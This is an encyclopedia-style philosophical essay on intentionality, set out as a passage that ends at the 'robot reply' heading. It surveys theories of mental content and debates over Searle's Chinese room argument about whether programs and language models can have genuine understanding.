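# Intentionality: whether genuine mental content can be implemented in an artificial system

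## What intentionality is

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Suppose that Ava hears a patter on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining. Her belief is about the weather. It represents the weather as rainy, so it is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. Rain also caused the puddle in her garden, but the puddle doesn't represent the weather as being any particular way, so it can't be true or false.

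Many other mental states share this feature. In examples from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a desire for a mosquito to buzz off is about the mosquito, a regret is about something in the past, and a perception is about whatever the perceiver sees or hears. Words, pictures and signposts are about things too. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can fly at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all and only mental states have intentionality, which many philosophers dispute. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the weaker claim that certain mental states have it, including beliefs and desires, while a general anxiety or gloom that is not about anything in particular does not.

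### Intention and intensionality

Despite the spelling, intentionality has no special connection with intending to do something. An intention to take an umbrella is an intentional state because it is about taking an umbrella, but a belief about the rain is just as intentional, even though it involves no plan to do anything.

Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of language. The extension of an expression is the set of things it is true of. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, because every creature with a heart also has a kidney, but they differ in meaning, and so in intension. A sentence is intensional if swapping one expression for another with the same extension can change whether the sentence is true. For example, "Lois Lane believes that she loves Superman" is true, but "Lois Lane believes that she loves Clark Kent" seems false, because Lois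 does not know that Clark Kent is Superman.

In 1956 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to define intentional states by the logic of the sentences that report them. On his proposal, replacing one name in such a report with another name for the same thing can make the report false. The report also does not imply that the object of the state exists or that what the person thinks is true. Kant could believe that phlogiston causes combustion although there is no phlogiston. Reports of beliefs usually fit these criteria, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples from other states. Knowledge is about things, yet nobody can know that phlogiston causes combustion unless it does. Seeing is also about things, yet if Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan at Woodstock, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, since they are the same man. The logic of the reports is therefore at best a rough guide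 to which states have intentionality.

### Why aboutness is puzzling

An ordinary relation holds only between things that exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, then both of them exist. Thought does not have this restriction. A person today can think about dinosaurs, or about the number seven, which has no location. Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, which did not exist. Brentano noticed this oddity and suggested in 1911 that thinking of something might be only "quasi-relational".

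True beliefs that something does not exist make the trouble worse. If Ava's belief that Pegasus does not exist is about Pegasus, it seems that there must be a Pegasus for it to be about, and then the belief is false. If there is no Pegasus, the belief seems to be about nothing. Bertrand Russell's answer, in 1905, was that "Pegasus" is short for a description such as "the winged horse". He analysed sentences of the form "the F is G" as

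∃x[Fx & ∀y(Fy → y = x) & Gx]

or, in words, exactly one thing is F, and that thing is G. What Ava believes is then that no unique winged horse exists, which is true and is not about Pegasus at all. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong preferred to accept that there are objects, the fountain of youth among them, that have properties but lack existence. Russell thought this far too generous, since it lets in round squares. On either view, aboutness cannot simply be contact with an object, because some thoughts have no existing object to be in contact with.

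Beliefs about existing objects raise a separate difficulty. Ava may believe that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist, without ever having seen him. Her belief is a state inside her, yet it would not be the same belief if it were not about that man, who may be a thousand miles away.

A thought also presents its object in a particular way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava sees Hesperus, the evening star, and believes that Hesperus is shining. She has also heard the name "Phosphorus" but thinks it refers to a different planet, so she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. Both names refer to Venus. By contrast, anyone who kicked Jospin in 2001 kicked the French prime minister, whatever the kicker knew about politics. In 1892, Gottlob Frege proposed that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference here is the planet,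 and the sense is a mode of presentation, roughly "the star that appears in the evening" for one name and "the star that appears in the morning" for the other. This also explains why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative when "Hesperus is Hesperus" cannot. If Frege is right, a complete list of the objects someone thinks about would still leave out part of what that person thinks.

Thoughts can be wrong, too. If the patter on Ava's roof came from a neighbour's sprinkler, her belief that it is raining is false, but it is still a belief about the weather, not a true belief about sprinklers. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and many take the capacity for it as a mark of real content. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) contrasts a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none with a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. On Keshet's view, the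 person is mistaken, while the thermometer is only malfunctioning. That seems right for thermometers, but it is less obvious why no machine could be mistaken as the person is. Explaining in physical terms what makes a state false is among the hardest tasks for a theory of content.

### Content, vehicle and attitude

If Ava believes that it is raining, the content of her belief is that it is raining. Her husband may hope that it is raining, and her daughter may fear that it is. All three states have the same content, but each person takes a different stance towards it. Philosophers call states like these, in which a person takes a stance towards a content, propositional attitudes. In everyday speech, "Ava's belief" can refer either to the state she is in or to what she believes.

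The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The vehicle of a written sentence is a pattern of ink, and that of a belief is presumably some pattern in the brain. Vehicles and contents have different properties (a belief about rain is not wet), and one content can have very different vehicles, as "it is raining" and "il pleut" do on paper. How widely the vehicles of mental content can vary depends on the theory of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes theories that trace content to causal connections with the world. On these theories, a state that represents kiwis could belong to a brain, a computer or even a hydraulic system. Searle does not hold such a theory, but he too separates a belief from any particular string of symbols, because the same belief can be expressed in indefinitely many ways in different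 languages.

Content alone does not settle whether a state is a belief or a desire. Searle marks that difference by *direction of fit*, which he and others illustrate with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a woman sends her husband to the grocer's with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. By the time they reach the checkout, the two lists contain exactly the same items, but they serve different purposes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if a list has butter on it and the basket holds margarine, the detective would correct the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

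Beliefs, like the detective's list, have what Searle calls the mind-to-world direction of fit. If Ava looks out and sees a dry street, she should give up her belief that it is raining. Desires, like the shopper's list, have the world-to-mind direction. A dry street gives her husband no reason to stop wanting rain. The content fixes what Searle calls the conditions of satisfaction, here that it is raining. The direction of fit determines whether the mind or the world is at fault when the two do not match.

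Classifying speech acts and mental states by their direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction misses some differences between them. Asserting that there is a black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and conjecturing it have the same direction of fit and the same conditions of satisfaction, but only the assertion invites the reply "How do you know?". A conviction and a hunch with the same content differ in a similar way.

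### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Ava's thought that it is raining has *original intentionality*, which means that its being about the rain does not derive from anyone's interpretation or use of it. Nobody else has to read the thought or agree to treat it as meaning anything.

The sentence "It is raining" has *derived intentionality*. It literally means that it is raining, but the same marks could have meant something else or nothing. They have their meaning only because English speakers use them in a certain way.

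Suppose that Ava's thermostat switches on the heating and she remarks that it thinks the room is cold. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, would call this *as-if intentionality*, which he insists is a figure of speech, like calling a dry lawn thirsty, and not a kind of intentionality. People find it convenient to talk this way because the thermostat does roughly what a person who felt cold would do.

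We can attribute intentionality to the same device both literally and figuratively. If the thermostat has a display, a reading of 22°C has derived intentionality, because people built the display to show temperatures and read it that way. Any opinion about the room that we attribute to the thermostat is still only as-if. Similarly, a sentence on a computer screen has a meaning for whoever reads it, whether or not the states of the machine that produced it have meaning of their own.

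Searle calls original intentionality "intrinsic", and he complains that readers misunderstand the term. He uses it only to distinguish real intentionality from the derived and the merely apparent kinds. He does not mean that intrinsic intentionality is mysterious or beyond the reach of science. The distinction is also compatible with the view that a thought's content depends on the thinker's relations to things outside the mind, although Searle rejects that view on other grounds.

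Searle's main argument for keeping real and as-if intentionality apart is that otherwise everything would have a mind. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt² to get there. He also quotes a pharmacology article that credits the gut with intelligence and a highly developed ability to make decisions. If such talk were literally true, having a mind would no longer distinguish people from stones. This is a good argument for drawing a line somewhere, but it does not establish where the line falls, and people have disagreed about that. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, was willing in 1979 to credit even thermostats with beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects original intentionality, as Searle understands it, even for human beings.

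The question for artificial systems is whether any of their states could have original intentionality, so that a state could be about the rain in its own right, as Ava's belief is. Hardly anyone denies that a computer's output can have derived intentionality, or that as-if descriptions of computers are useful.

### Programs and language models

A program is a set of rules for operating on symbols by their form, so following the rules requires only telling the symbols apart by shape. For example, a rule might be to print the string UMBRELLA on finding the string RAIN, which a person who knew no English could follow. In a computer, the symbols are physical states such as voltages, which engineers interpret as 1s and 0s, and the circuits turn one pattern of voltages into the next as the rules prescribe. A program does nothing until a machine runs it. Implementation is the relation between a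 program and a physical system that carries out its computation. The programs that Searle discussed in 1980 used rules and facts that people had written by hand. Roger Schank's group at Yale, for example, gave a program information about restaurants so that it could answer questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, that engineers train to predict text. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

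pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During training, the network processes enormous amounts of mostly human writing. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make the tokens that came next in the writing slightly more probable. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, and reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

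Engineers write the code for a language model's arithmetic, but what the model can do with the word "rain" depends on the numbers that training produces, not on a hand-written rule about rain and umbrellas. The running model is still a program, because the computer operates on those numbers by their form, just as it would on Schank's rules. But if a language model has any states with content, their vehicles are probably patterns of activation that no programmer designed or labelled.

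## Whether a mental state must be about something

### Brentano's thesis

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano set out to say what psychology studies. His answer was mental phenomena, each of which has something as its object. Whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever loves loves something or someone. He added that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". What philosophers now call Brentano's thesis has two parts:

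1. All mental states are about something.
2. Only mental states are about something.

Brentano's own claim differed from this modern version. The philosopher Tim Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality* that Brentano used "phenomenon" to mean an appearance, so his physical phenomena were colours, sounds and warmth as people experience them, not atoms or brains. When Ava hears the patter on her roof, her hearing is a mental phenomenon whose object is the sound. The sound is a physical phenomenon and has no object. Brentano called this feature of mental phenomena "intentional inexistence", meaning that the object exists *in* the mental act, although many later readers took him to mean that it might not exist.

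Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, finds six marks of the mental in Brentano's book, and aboutness is only one of them. Another is that people know their own mental acts through inner perception, such as the awareness of hearing a sound while hearing it. Kriegel compares these two marks with two facts about water. People first picked out water as the clear liquid they drink, and later learned that its underlying nature is H₂O. On Kriegel's reading, we likewise pick out mental phenomena through inner perception, and intentionality is the underlying nature they share. Anything else with that nature would then count as mental too.

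Brentano thought that every mental act is conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*, he explained apparent exceptions as conscious acts of very low intensity. Most philosophers now accept unconscious mental states. A person in a dreamless sleep, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. The modern thesis that every mental state is about something therefore covers many states that Brentano would not have recognised.

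### Pain

It sounds silly to ask what a headache is about. The philosopher Colin McGinn made this into an argument in 1982, observing that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pains.

Michael Tye, in *Another Look at Representationalism about Pain*, replies that a pain represents damage to the body at a certain place. His best evidence comes from pains that seem inaccurate. A man who has lost his right leg may still feel pain in it, which Tye treats as a hallucination of a leg. Someone with a heart problem may feel pain in a healthy left arm, and may rub the arm or think something is wrong with it. If these pains misrepresent the body, then pain has content. Tye also matches kinds of pain to kinds of damage. A throbbing pain represents a rapidly pulsing disorder, and an ache represents a region inside the body without sharp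 boundaries.

Pain without any damage is still pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point against identifying pain with a physical condition of the body part that hurts, since a person with phantom pain would then not be in pain. Tye can answer this objection because he holds that "pain" refers both to an experience and to what the experience represents. The man with the missing leg has the experience, even though what it represents is not there.

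Evidence that pain often fails to match bodily damage is harder for Tye to explain. Coninx (2021), in *Strong representationalism and bodily sensations*, points out that persisting pain affects about 20% of people, and that many chronic pains come from changes in the nervous system without any matching damage. Muscles hurt during exercise long before they are at risk. An inflamed appendix can cause pain across the whole lower abdomen, and people feel less pain when they expect relief or have support from someone close to them. Defenders of Tye's view can say that pain works like an oversensitive smoke alarm, because a missed injury harms an animal more than a false alarm does. Coninx replies that the biological benefits of pain are too varied for its function to be signalling damage.

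These findings count against the view that the content of pain is damage, but pain might have some other content. In *Imperativism* (The Brains Blog, 2015), the philosopher Colin Klein proposes that a pain is a command to protect a part of the body, such as an ankle that should not bear weight. Commands have content, but they are neither true nor false. A phantom pain is then misleading in the same way as the command "Close the door!" in a room without a door. On this view, pain has a world-to-mind direction of fit, like a desire.

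*Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane, 1998) defends the more modest claim that a person who feels a pain is aware of a part of their body. To concentrate on an ache in her hand, Ava has to concentrate on her hand. She is aware of it as her hand and not as an arrangement of bones and tendons, so the pain presents its object in a particular way, as thoughts do. People with phantom pains also feel the pain as located in their body, which seems to them to extend further than it does.

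Crane adds, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Ava could have two pains that felt exactly alike except that one was in her left hand and the other in her right. The pains would differ in what they are directed on. He concedes that the nagging quality of a toothache does not seem to be about anything. He claims only that every mental state has some intentionality, not that intentionality accounts for everything in it. The felt location of pain is good evidence for this weaker claim, at least for pains that have a location.

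### Anxiety and other moods

In *The nature of Intentional states* (1983), Searle says that some moods are not about anything, and lists some forms of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety. For example, Ava might wake up anxious and have no answer when her husband asks what she is anxious about.

Crane argues that a person's inability to say what she is anxious about does not settle whether her anxiety is about something, because people are not always the best authorities on their own minds. He also rejects the reply that the anxiety is about whatever caused it. A drug can make someone hate a person, but the hatred is about the person, not the drug.

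Crane's main argument concerns what makes directed and undirected anxiety both anxiety. If undirected anxiety is about nothing, he thinks, what they share must be a raw feeling, or *quale*, that is not about anything. But philosophers who believe in qualia usually hold that any quale could have accompanied a different state, so that green things might look to one person as red things look to another. Contentment should then be able to feel to someone exactly as anxiety feels to Ava, which is much harder to believe. Crane prefers a view he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, that moods are ways of apprehending the world. An anxious person experiences the world as a threat to themselves, and a depressed person experiences it as pointless.

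Searle's defenders could reply to this argument that some feelings cannot be separated from their usual role. Perhaps agitation is part of how anxiety feels, and nothing that felt agitated could be contentment. Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, objects instead to the positive proposal. Crane holds that an intentional state can have an object that does not exist, and that it presents its object under some aspect. Voltolini finds it unclear how anyone could be depressed about a world that did not exist, or how depression could present the world in a way that kept someone from recognising it as the same world. Whether every mood is about something remains open.

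### Sentences, tree rings and compasses

Sentences seem to be counterexamples to the claim that only mental states are about something, since a book can be about dinosaurs but has no mind. The usual reply is that its sentences have only derived intentionality, so the claim to test is that only mental states have *original* intentionality.

Tree rings are a better counterexample, because a tree with forty rings is about forty years old whether or not anyone counts them. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on relations of this kind, in which one thing carries information about another because a law of nature connects them.

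Such information is even a little like thought, because we cannot freely swap one description of a place for another when we report what a compass indicates or what someone believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a compass carries information about the location of the North Pole. Even if polar bears live at the North Pole, the compass carries no information about where polar bears live, because no law makes them live there.

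The resemblance is limited, though. If a law connects electric current with voltage, an instrument that indicates a current also indicates a voltage difference, but a person can believe that a current is flowing without believing anything about voltage. Misrepresentation is another difference. If a drought causes a tree to grow two rings in one year, a botanist who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but the mistake is in the botanist's judgment and not in the rings. Tree rings and compass needles have at most a weaker kind of aboutness that doesn't allow for misrepresentation.

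Some philosophers have looked for intentionality in physical dispositions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it, so the disposition seems to point to an event that may never happen. This is a little like thinking of something that does not exist. But if the glass never breaks, nothing about it was false. Such cases lead Crane to reject Chisholm's attempt to define intentionality by the logic of our reports of mental states, because reports of causes, probabilities and dispositions also have the logical features Chisholm listed.

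### The dilemma about physicalism

Chisholm and the American philosopher W. V. Quine agreed that nobody can explain words such as "believes" and "wants" without using other words of the same kind. Chisholm concluded that Brentano was right about the mind and that the mental cannot be reduced to the physical. In 1960, Quine argued that philosophers could either treat talk of beliefs as indispensable and give up physicalism, the view that everything is physical, or keep physicalism and accept that such talk has no basis.

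Crane points out that "not mental" and "not physical" mean different things. If Ava's beliefs about the weather are states of her brain, then some physical things are about the weather, but it could still be true that only mental things are about anything. Brentano's thesis in its modern form is therefore compatible with physicalism, and a computer's being physical does not by itself show that its states lack content.

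A physicalist who accepts that beliefs exist still has to explain how physical states come to have content. Dretske described the task as learning to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". To succeed, the explanation must use only things that are not yet mental, such as causal connections or biological functions.

### What survives, and who disagrees

If Ava's belief that it is raining had no content, there would be nothing for her to be right or wrong about, and nothing to distinguish this belief from her belief that five is a prime number. A desire without content could never be satisfied, because nothing would count as getting what the person wanted. Understanding is always understanding something, such as a sentence or a joke. Searle allows that some moods lack content, but he makes no such exception for beliefs and desires.

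The content of a mental state need not be a whole proposition. Crane points out that someone who picks a number from one to ten simply thinks of a number, such as seven. When Ava loves her daughter, the object of her love is a person. Whether or not headaches are about anything, beliefs, desires and acts of understanding must be about something.

Richard Rorty doubted that all mental states share a distinguishing feature. He thought that pains and beliefs have nothing in common "except our refusal to call them 'physical'". Noam Chomsky sees no need to look for such a feature, since chemists manage without a criterion for what counts as chemical. This is a fair objection to the search for a definition of the mental. But the point about belief does not depend on that search, just as chemists do not need to define the chemical to work out what makes something an acid.

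Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland take the second option in Quine's dilemma and deny that there are any beliefs or desires. They can accept that a belief would need content and still hold that nothing meets that description. If they are right, Ava has no beliefs either, so a computer's lack of them is not a limitation specific to machines.

### Content without belief

Crane writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia that if we could establish that computers had original intentionality, it would be natural to say that they had minds. But some states inside people seem to have content without being beliefs or anything else we would ordinarily count as part of what a person thinks.

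Early vision contains many states that represent something. Ava's eyes are about six centimetres apart, so each receives a slightly different image of the cup in front of her. Her visual system registers the differences between the two images and uses them to estimate how far away each part of the cup is. Vision scientists commonly describe the states involved as representing these differences. The estimates can be wrong, as when a flat screen looks deep at a 3D film.

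Ava, however, has no beliefs about the differences between her retinal images, and may not know that there are any. She cannot report their size or use it to work out anything else, although her visual system uses it all the time. In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich called states like the ones that register these differences *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. He argued that, unlike beliefs, they are inaccessible to consciousness and largely cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning.

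These states belong to someone who has a mind, so they directly show only that content is not enough for belief. But suppose an engineer built a camera that estimated depth in the same way and did nothing else. Even if its states had content of their own, it would be odd to say that the camera believed or wanted anything. Crane allows that the brain's information-processing may have a primitive kind of intentionality. Searle denies that states which could never become conscious are mental. Chomsky rejects this restriction because it would exclude much of what cognitive science studies. Neither Crane's position nor Searle's implies that the states of early vision are beliefs.

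A belief usually has connections that these states lack. If Ava believes that it is raining and remembers that her washing is outside, she can conclude that the washing is getting wet. If she then sees that the water is coming from the neighbour's sprinkler, she can give up both the belief and the conclusion. Her belief also affects what she does, but only together with her desires. She takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and leaves it at home if she wants to feel the rain.

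This is close to what the philosopher Ned Block calls *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. Belief cannot require such availability at every moment, or Ava would lose most of her beliefs whenever she fell asleep. It also cannot require perfect integration, because people forget to apply what they know and often hold conflicting beliefs. Some integration and some role in guiding action seem necessary, but there is no agreed minimum.

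### The form of the requirement

The claim about belief that the arguments over artificial minds need is this:

*A system has beliefs, desires or understanding only if some of its states have original content.*

Derived content is not enough to give something mental states. If Ava writes "It is raining" in her diary, the diary contains a sentence about the weather but does not believe that it is raining. A road sign has no beliefs either, even though it affects what drivers do.

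The requirement covers only some of a system's states because of a disputed case. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record what he learns. They argued that he believes the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street even before he looks up the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that the marks in a notebook have only derived content. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a belief can be stored in marks whose content is derived. Even then, Otto can read his notes and act on them only because he has other states with content of their own.

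Dennett rejects a sharp line between original and derived intentionality, but he could accept the requirement if "original" means only that the system's content has the same kind of basis as people's.

If running a program could never give a system original content, then running a program would not be enough for belief, desire or understanding. The system might still feel something, unless every sensation needs content too. Finding original content in a machine would remove one objection to saying that it has beliefs, but its states would still need the right connections with one another and with what the machine does.

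## The argument that a program cannot supply meaning

In 1980, John Searle published a thought experiment meant to show that running a program can never, by itself, give a system original content. Critics have attacked it ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle's argument.

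### The Chinese room

Searle argues against a thesis he calls strong AI, that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He does not object to weak AI, which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind. His main example is the restaurant program from Schank's group at Yale. Besides the story of the burnt hamburger, he describes one in which a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story states whether the man ate the hamburger, but people can easily answer that question, and so could Schank's program, using stored information about restaurants that Schank's group called a "script".

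Supporters of strong AI conclude that such a computer literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle does not attribute these claims to Schank, but he points out that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as humans.

Searle tests the claims by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked this way. He imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks like meaningless squiggles to him. People outside give him a large batch of it, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols by shape alone. Searle does not know that the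 people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Suppose the rules are so good that his Chinese answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He would then pass the Turing test in Chinese, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Yet Searle knows that the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. The English stories serve as a control, because the person, the room and the quality of the answers are the same and only the understanding differs.

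Alan Turing put a person in the place of a computer before Searle did. In 1948, he described a "paper machine", a set of written instructions for playing chess that someone could follow without knowing the game. Searle added the question of whether the person following the instructions understands anything.

Some early critics objected that the symbols in the room are not meaningless, since they are Chinese. Searle replied that this meaning is only derived and that he was asking about original intentionality, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. Others pointed out that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, and said that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said he understood no Chinese at all, and he thought the same was true of Schank's computer.

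### The narrow argument and the broad one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow argument in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, there could be a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" matters because if Searle took Chinese lessons in the evenings, he would understand the questions while he ran the program, but not because he ran it. The argument also does not require the program to exist already. In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the scenario as science fiction because no program could converse that well, but language models now can.

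The broad argument concerns programs and minds in general. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, presents it as a derivation from axioms. "Syntax" here means the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and "semantics" means content:

- Axiom 1: Programs are formal (syntactic).
- Axiom 2: Minds have contents (semantics).
- Axiom 3: Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough for it.
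- Conclusion: A program is not the same thing as a mind, and is not enough for one.

Searle offers the Chinese room in support of axiom 3. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland object that this axiom already carries 90 percent of the weight of the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the axiom.

Searle says that the room demonstrated axiom 3, and he also calls the axiom a logical truth, true by definition. A description of symbols by their shapes does, by definition, leave out what they mean, just as a description of a book by its weight leaves out the plot. But Searle needs the further claim that going through certain formal steps could never be what gives something content, and that does not follow from the definition.

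Searle has another argument, besides the Chinese room, that a program cannot supply meaning. He imagines sitting in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He says there is no limit to how people could interpret the symbols, so they have no meaning of their own.

This argument is convincing for marks on paper but less so for the states of a working system. Somebody could also map the firing of Ava's neurons onto chess moves, but that would not turn her thoughts into thoughts about chess. A state may therefore have content of its own even if outsiders can interpret it in many ways, so axiom 3 depends heavily on the Chinese room thought experiment for support.

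### The systems reply and the memorised rulebook

The most common objection is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room does not. The system includes the man, the rulebook, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper. On this view, nobody should expect one component to understand Chinese by itself. The philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processor.

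Searle finds it hard to believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese and some bits of paper could together make up something that does. But his main answer is to imagine that the man memorises the rulebook and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. Since the whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means, Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

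That last step assumes that if a person cannot do something, no part of the person can. The philosopher Jack Copeland attacked this assumption with a story in which fanatical researchers take over part of a man's brain and use it to solve tensor equations without his knowledge. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, finds the story wildly implausible. A more ordinary counterexample is Ava's visual system, which computes distances from the differences between her retinal images, although she could not do the geometry herself.

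Ned Block argues that the memorised version puts two systems in one body. During working hours, if someone addresses the man in English, he asks them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five o'clock he stops work and becomes a monolingual English speaker again. Block points out in *Block's Reply* that Searle infers that the Chinese system has no thoughts from the fact that the man is unaware of any. That inference is invalid, because in real cases of multiple personality one personality is often unaware of another.

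Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in 1980. The English subsystem, he says, knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to think that the Chinese subsystem understands anything is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. Searle adds that if taking things in, transforming them and putting things out were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too.

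Searle is right that defenders of the systems reply cannot simply assert that the system understands. But his own description of the Chinese subsystem assumes that it does not. The man knows only about squiggles, but the two sides disagree about whether anything else in him knows more. The stomach is also a poor comparison. To answer any question a Chinese speaker might ask about a story, a program would need a structure that nothing in digestion resembles, so a defender can credit the program with understanding without crediting every organ with it.

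### The virtual mind reply

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether the man or the room understands, because running a program might create a new agent distinct from both, much as a games console creates the characters in a game. One console can run both a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but the console cannot be both clever and stupid.

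According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole thinks Searle's example is misleading because Searle describes so little of the conversation. Schank's program answered only questions about people in restaurants. In an unrestricted conversation, people outside the room would ask "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height, address or breakfast, because his diligence is the only thing about him that helps produce them. Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If the two speakers are minds, they have incompatible traits, so they cannot both be identical to the man or the room.

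Tim Maudlin concludes that Searle has not ruled out separate minds existing in the same system at once. John Haugeland makes a related objection to the case in which Searle memorises the rulebook. He argues that if Searle consciously carried out the steps that would implement another mind, Searle should not expect to find that mind's thoughts among his own.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that carrying out instructions could produce a disembodied understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of whoever carries them out. Cole's examples do not remove this doubt, because they show only that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle. A novelist can write letters from a Chinese sailor and a Korean widow, with different memories, even if neither of them exists.

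That is still a serious problem for the narrow argument. Searle concluded that nobody understood Chinese because he did not understand it himself, but on Cole's account he would not understand it whether or not somebody else did.

### From "the man does not understand" to "nothing does"

Copeland makes this point without claiming that anything in the room understands. He calls the man Clerk and compares Searle's reasoning to an argument about tax. If Clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, it does not follow that the organisation he works for has none. Damper objects that company law creates organisations so that they can own things, and that nothing similar is true of the room. The difference is real, but Copeland needs only an example in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. Damper is more convincing when he says that Copeland's point is not really new, because a cautious version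 of the systems reply also claims only that the whole system *could* understand.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, argues that Searle's step from the man in the room to programs in general assumes that if the man lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, then syntax is not sufficient for content. Shaffer describes a possible world like ours but with an additional law of nature, by which content emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols. In that world, a man whose rulebook was not rich enough would understand nothing, although richer syntax would produce understanding. Such a world is not contradictory, so Shaffer concludes that Searle's assumption is unproved and probably false.

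Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer misinterprets the modal scope of a major premise, which means how much of it the words "possibly" and "necessarily" apply to. To see why scope matters, let P mean that the right program is running and U that something thereby understands. Write □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Strong AI, as Searle defined it in 1990, holds that anything running the right program *must* be thinking, because there is nothing more to thinking than that:

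□(P → U)

To refute this, Searle needs only one possible case in which the program runs and nothing understands:

◇(P & ¬U)

He does not need the much stronger claim that running a program could never produce understanding under any laws of nature:

□(P → ¬U)

Shaffer's world, where an extra law links syntax to content, is a counterexample only to the stronger claim. It is no objection to "syntax is not sufficient" if that just means that syntax does not *guarantee* content.

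Searle's argument still has a gap on this reading, because he needs a case in which *nothing* understands, and the room is only a case in which the man does not. Even if he closed the gap, he would not refute a more modest position. Simon and another AI researcher, Eisenstadt, distinguish *logical* strong AI, the claim that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands, from the *empirical* claim that engineers could program a computer that meets our ordinary criteria for understanding. They accept that Searle has refuted the logical claim, but think there is overwhelming evidence for the empirical one.

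### The robot reply

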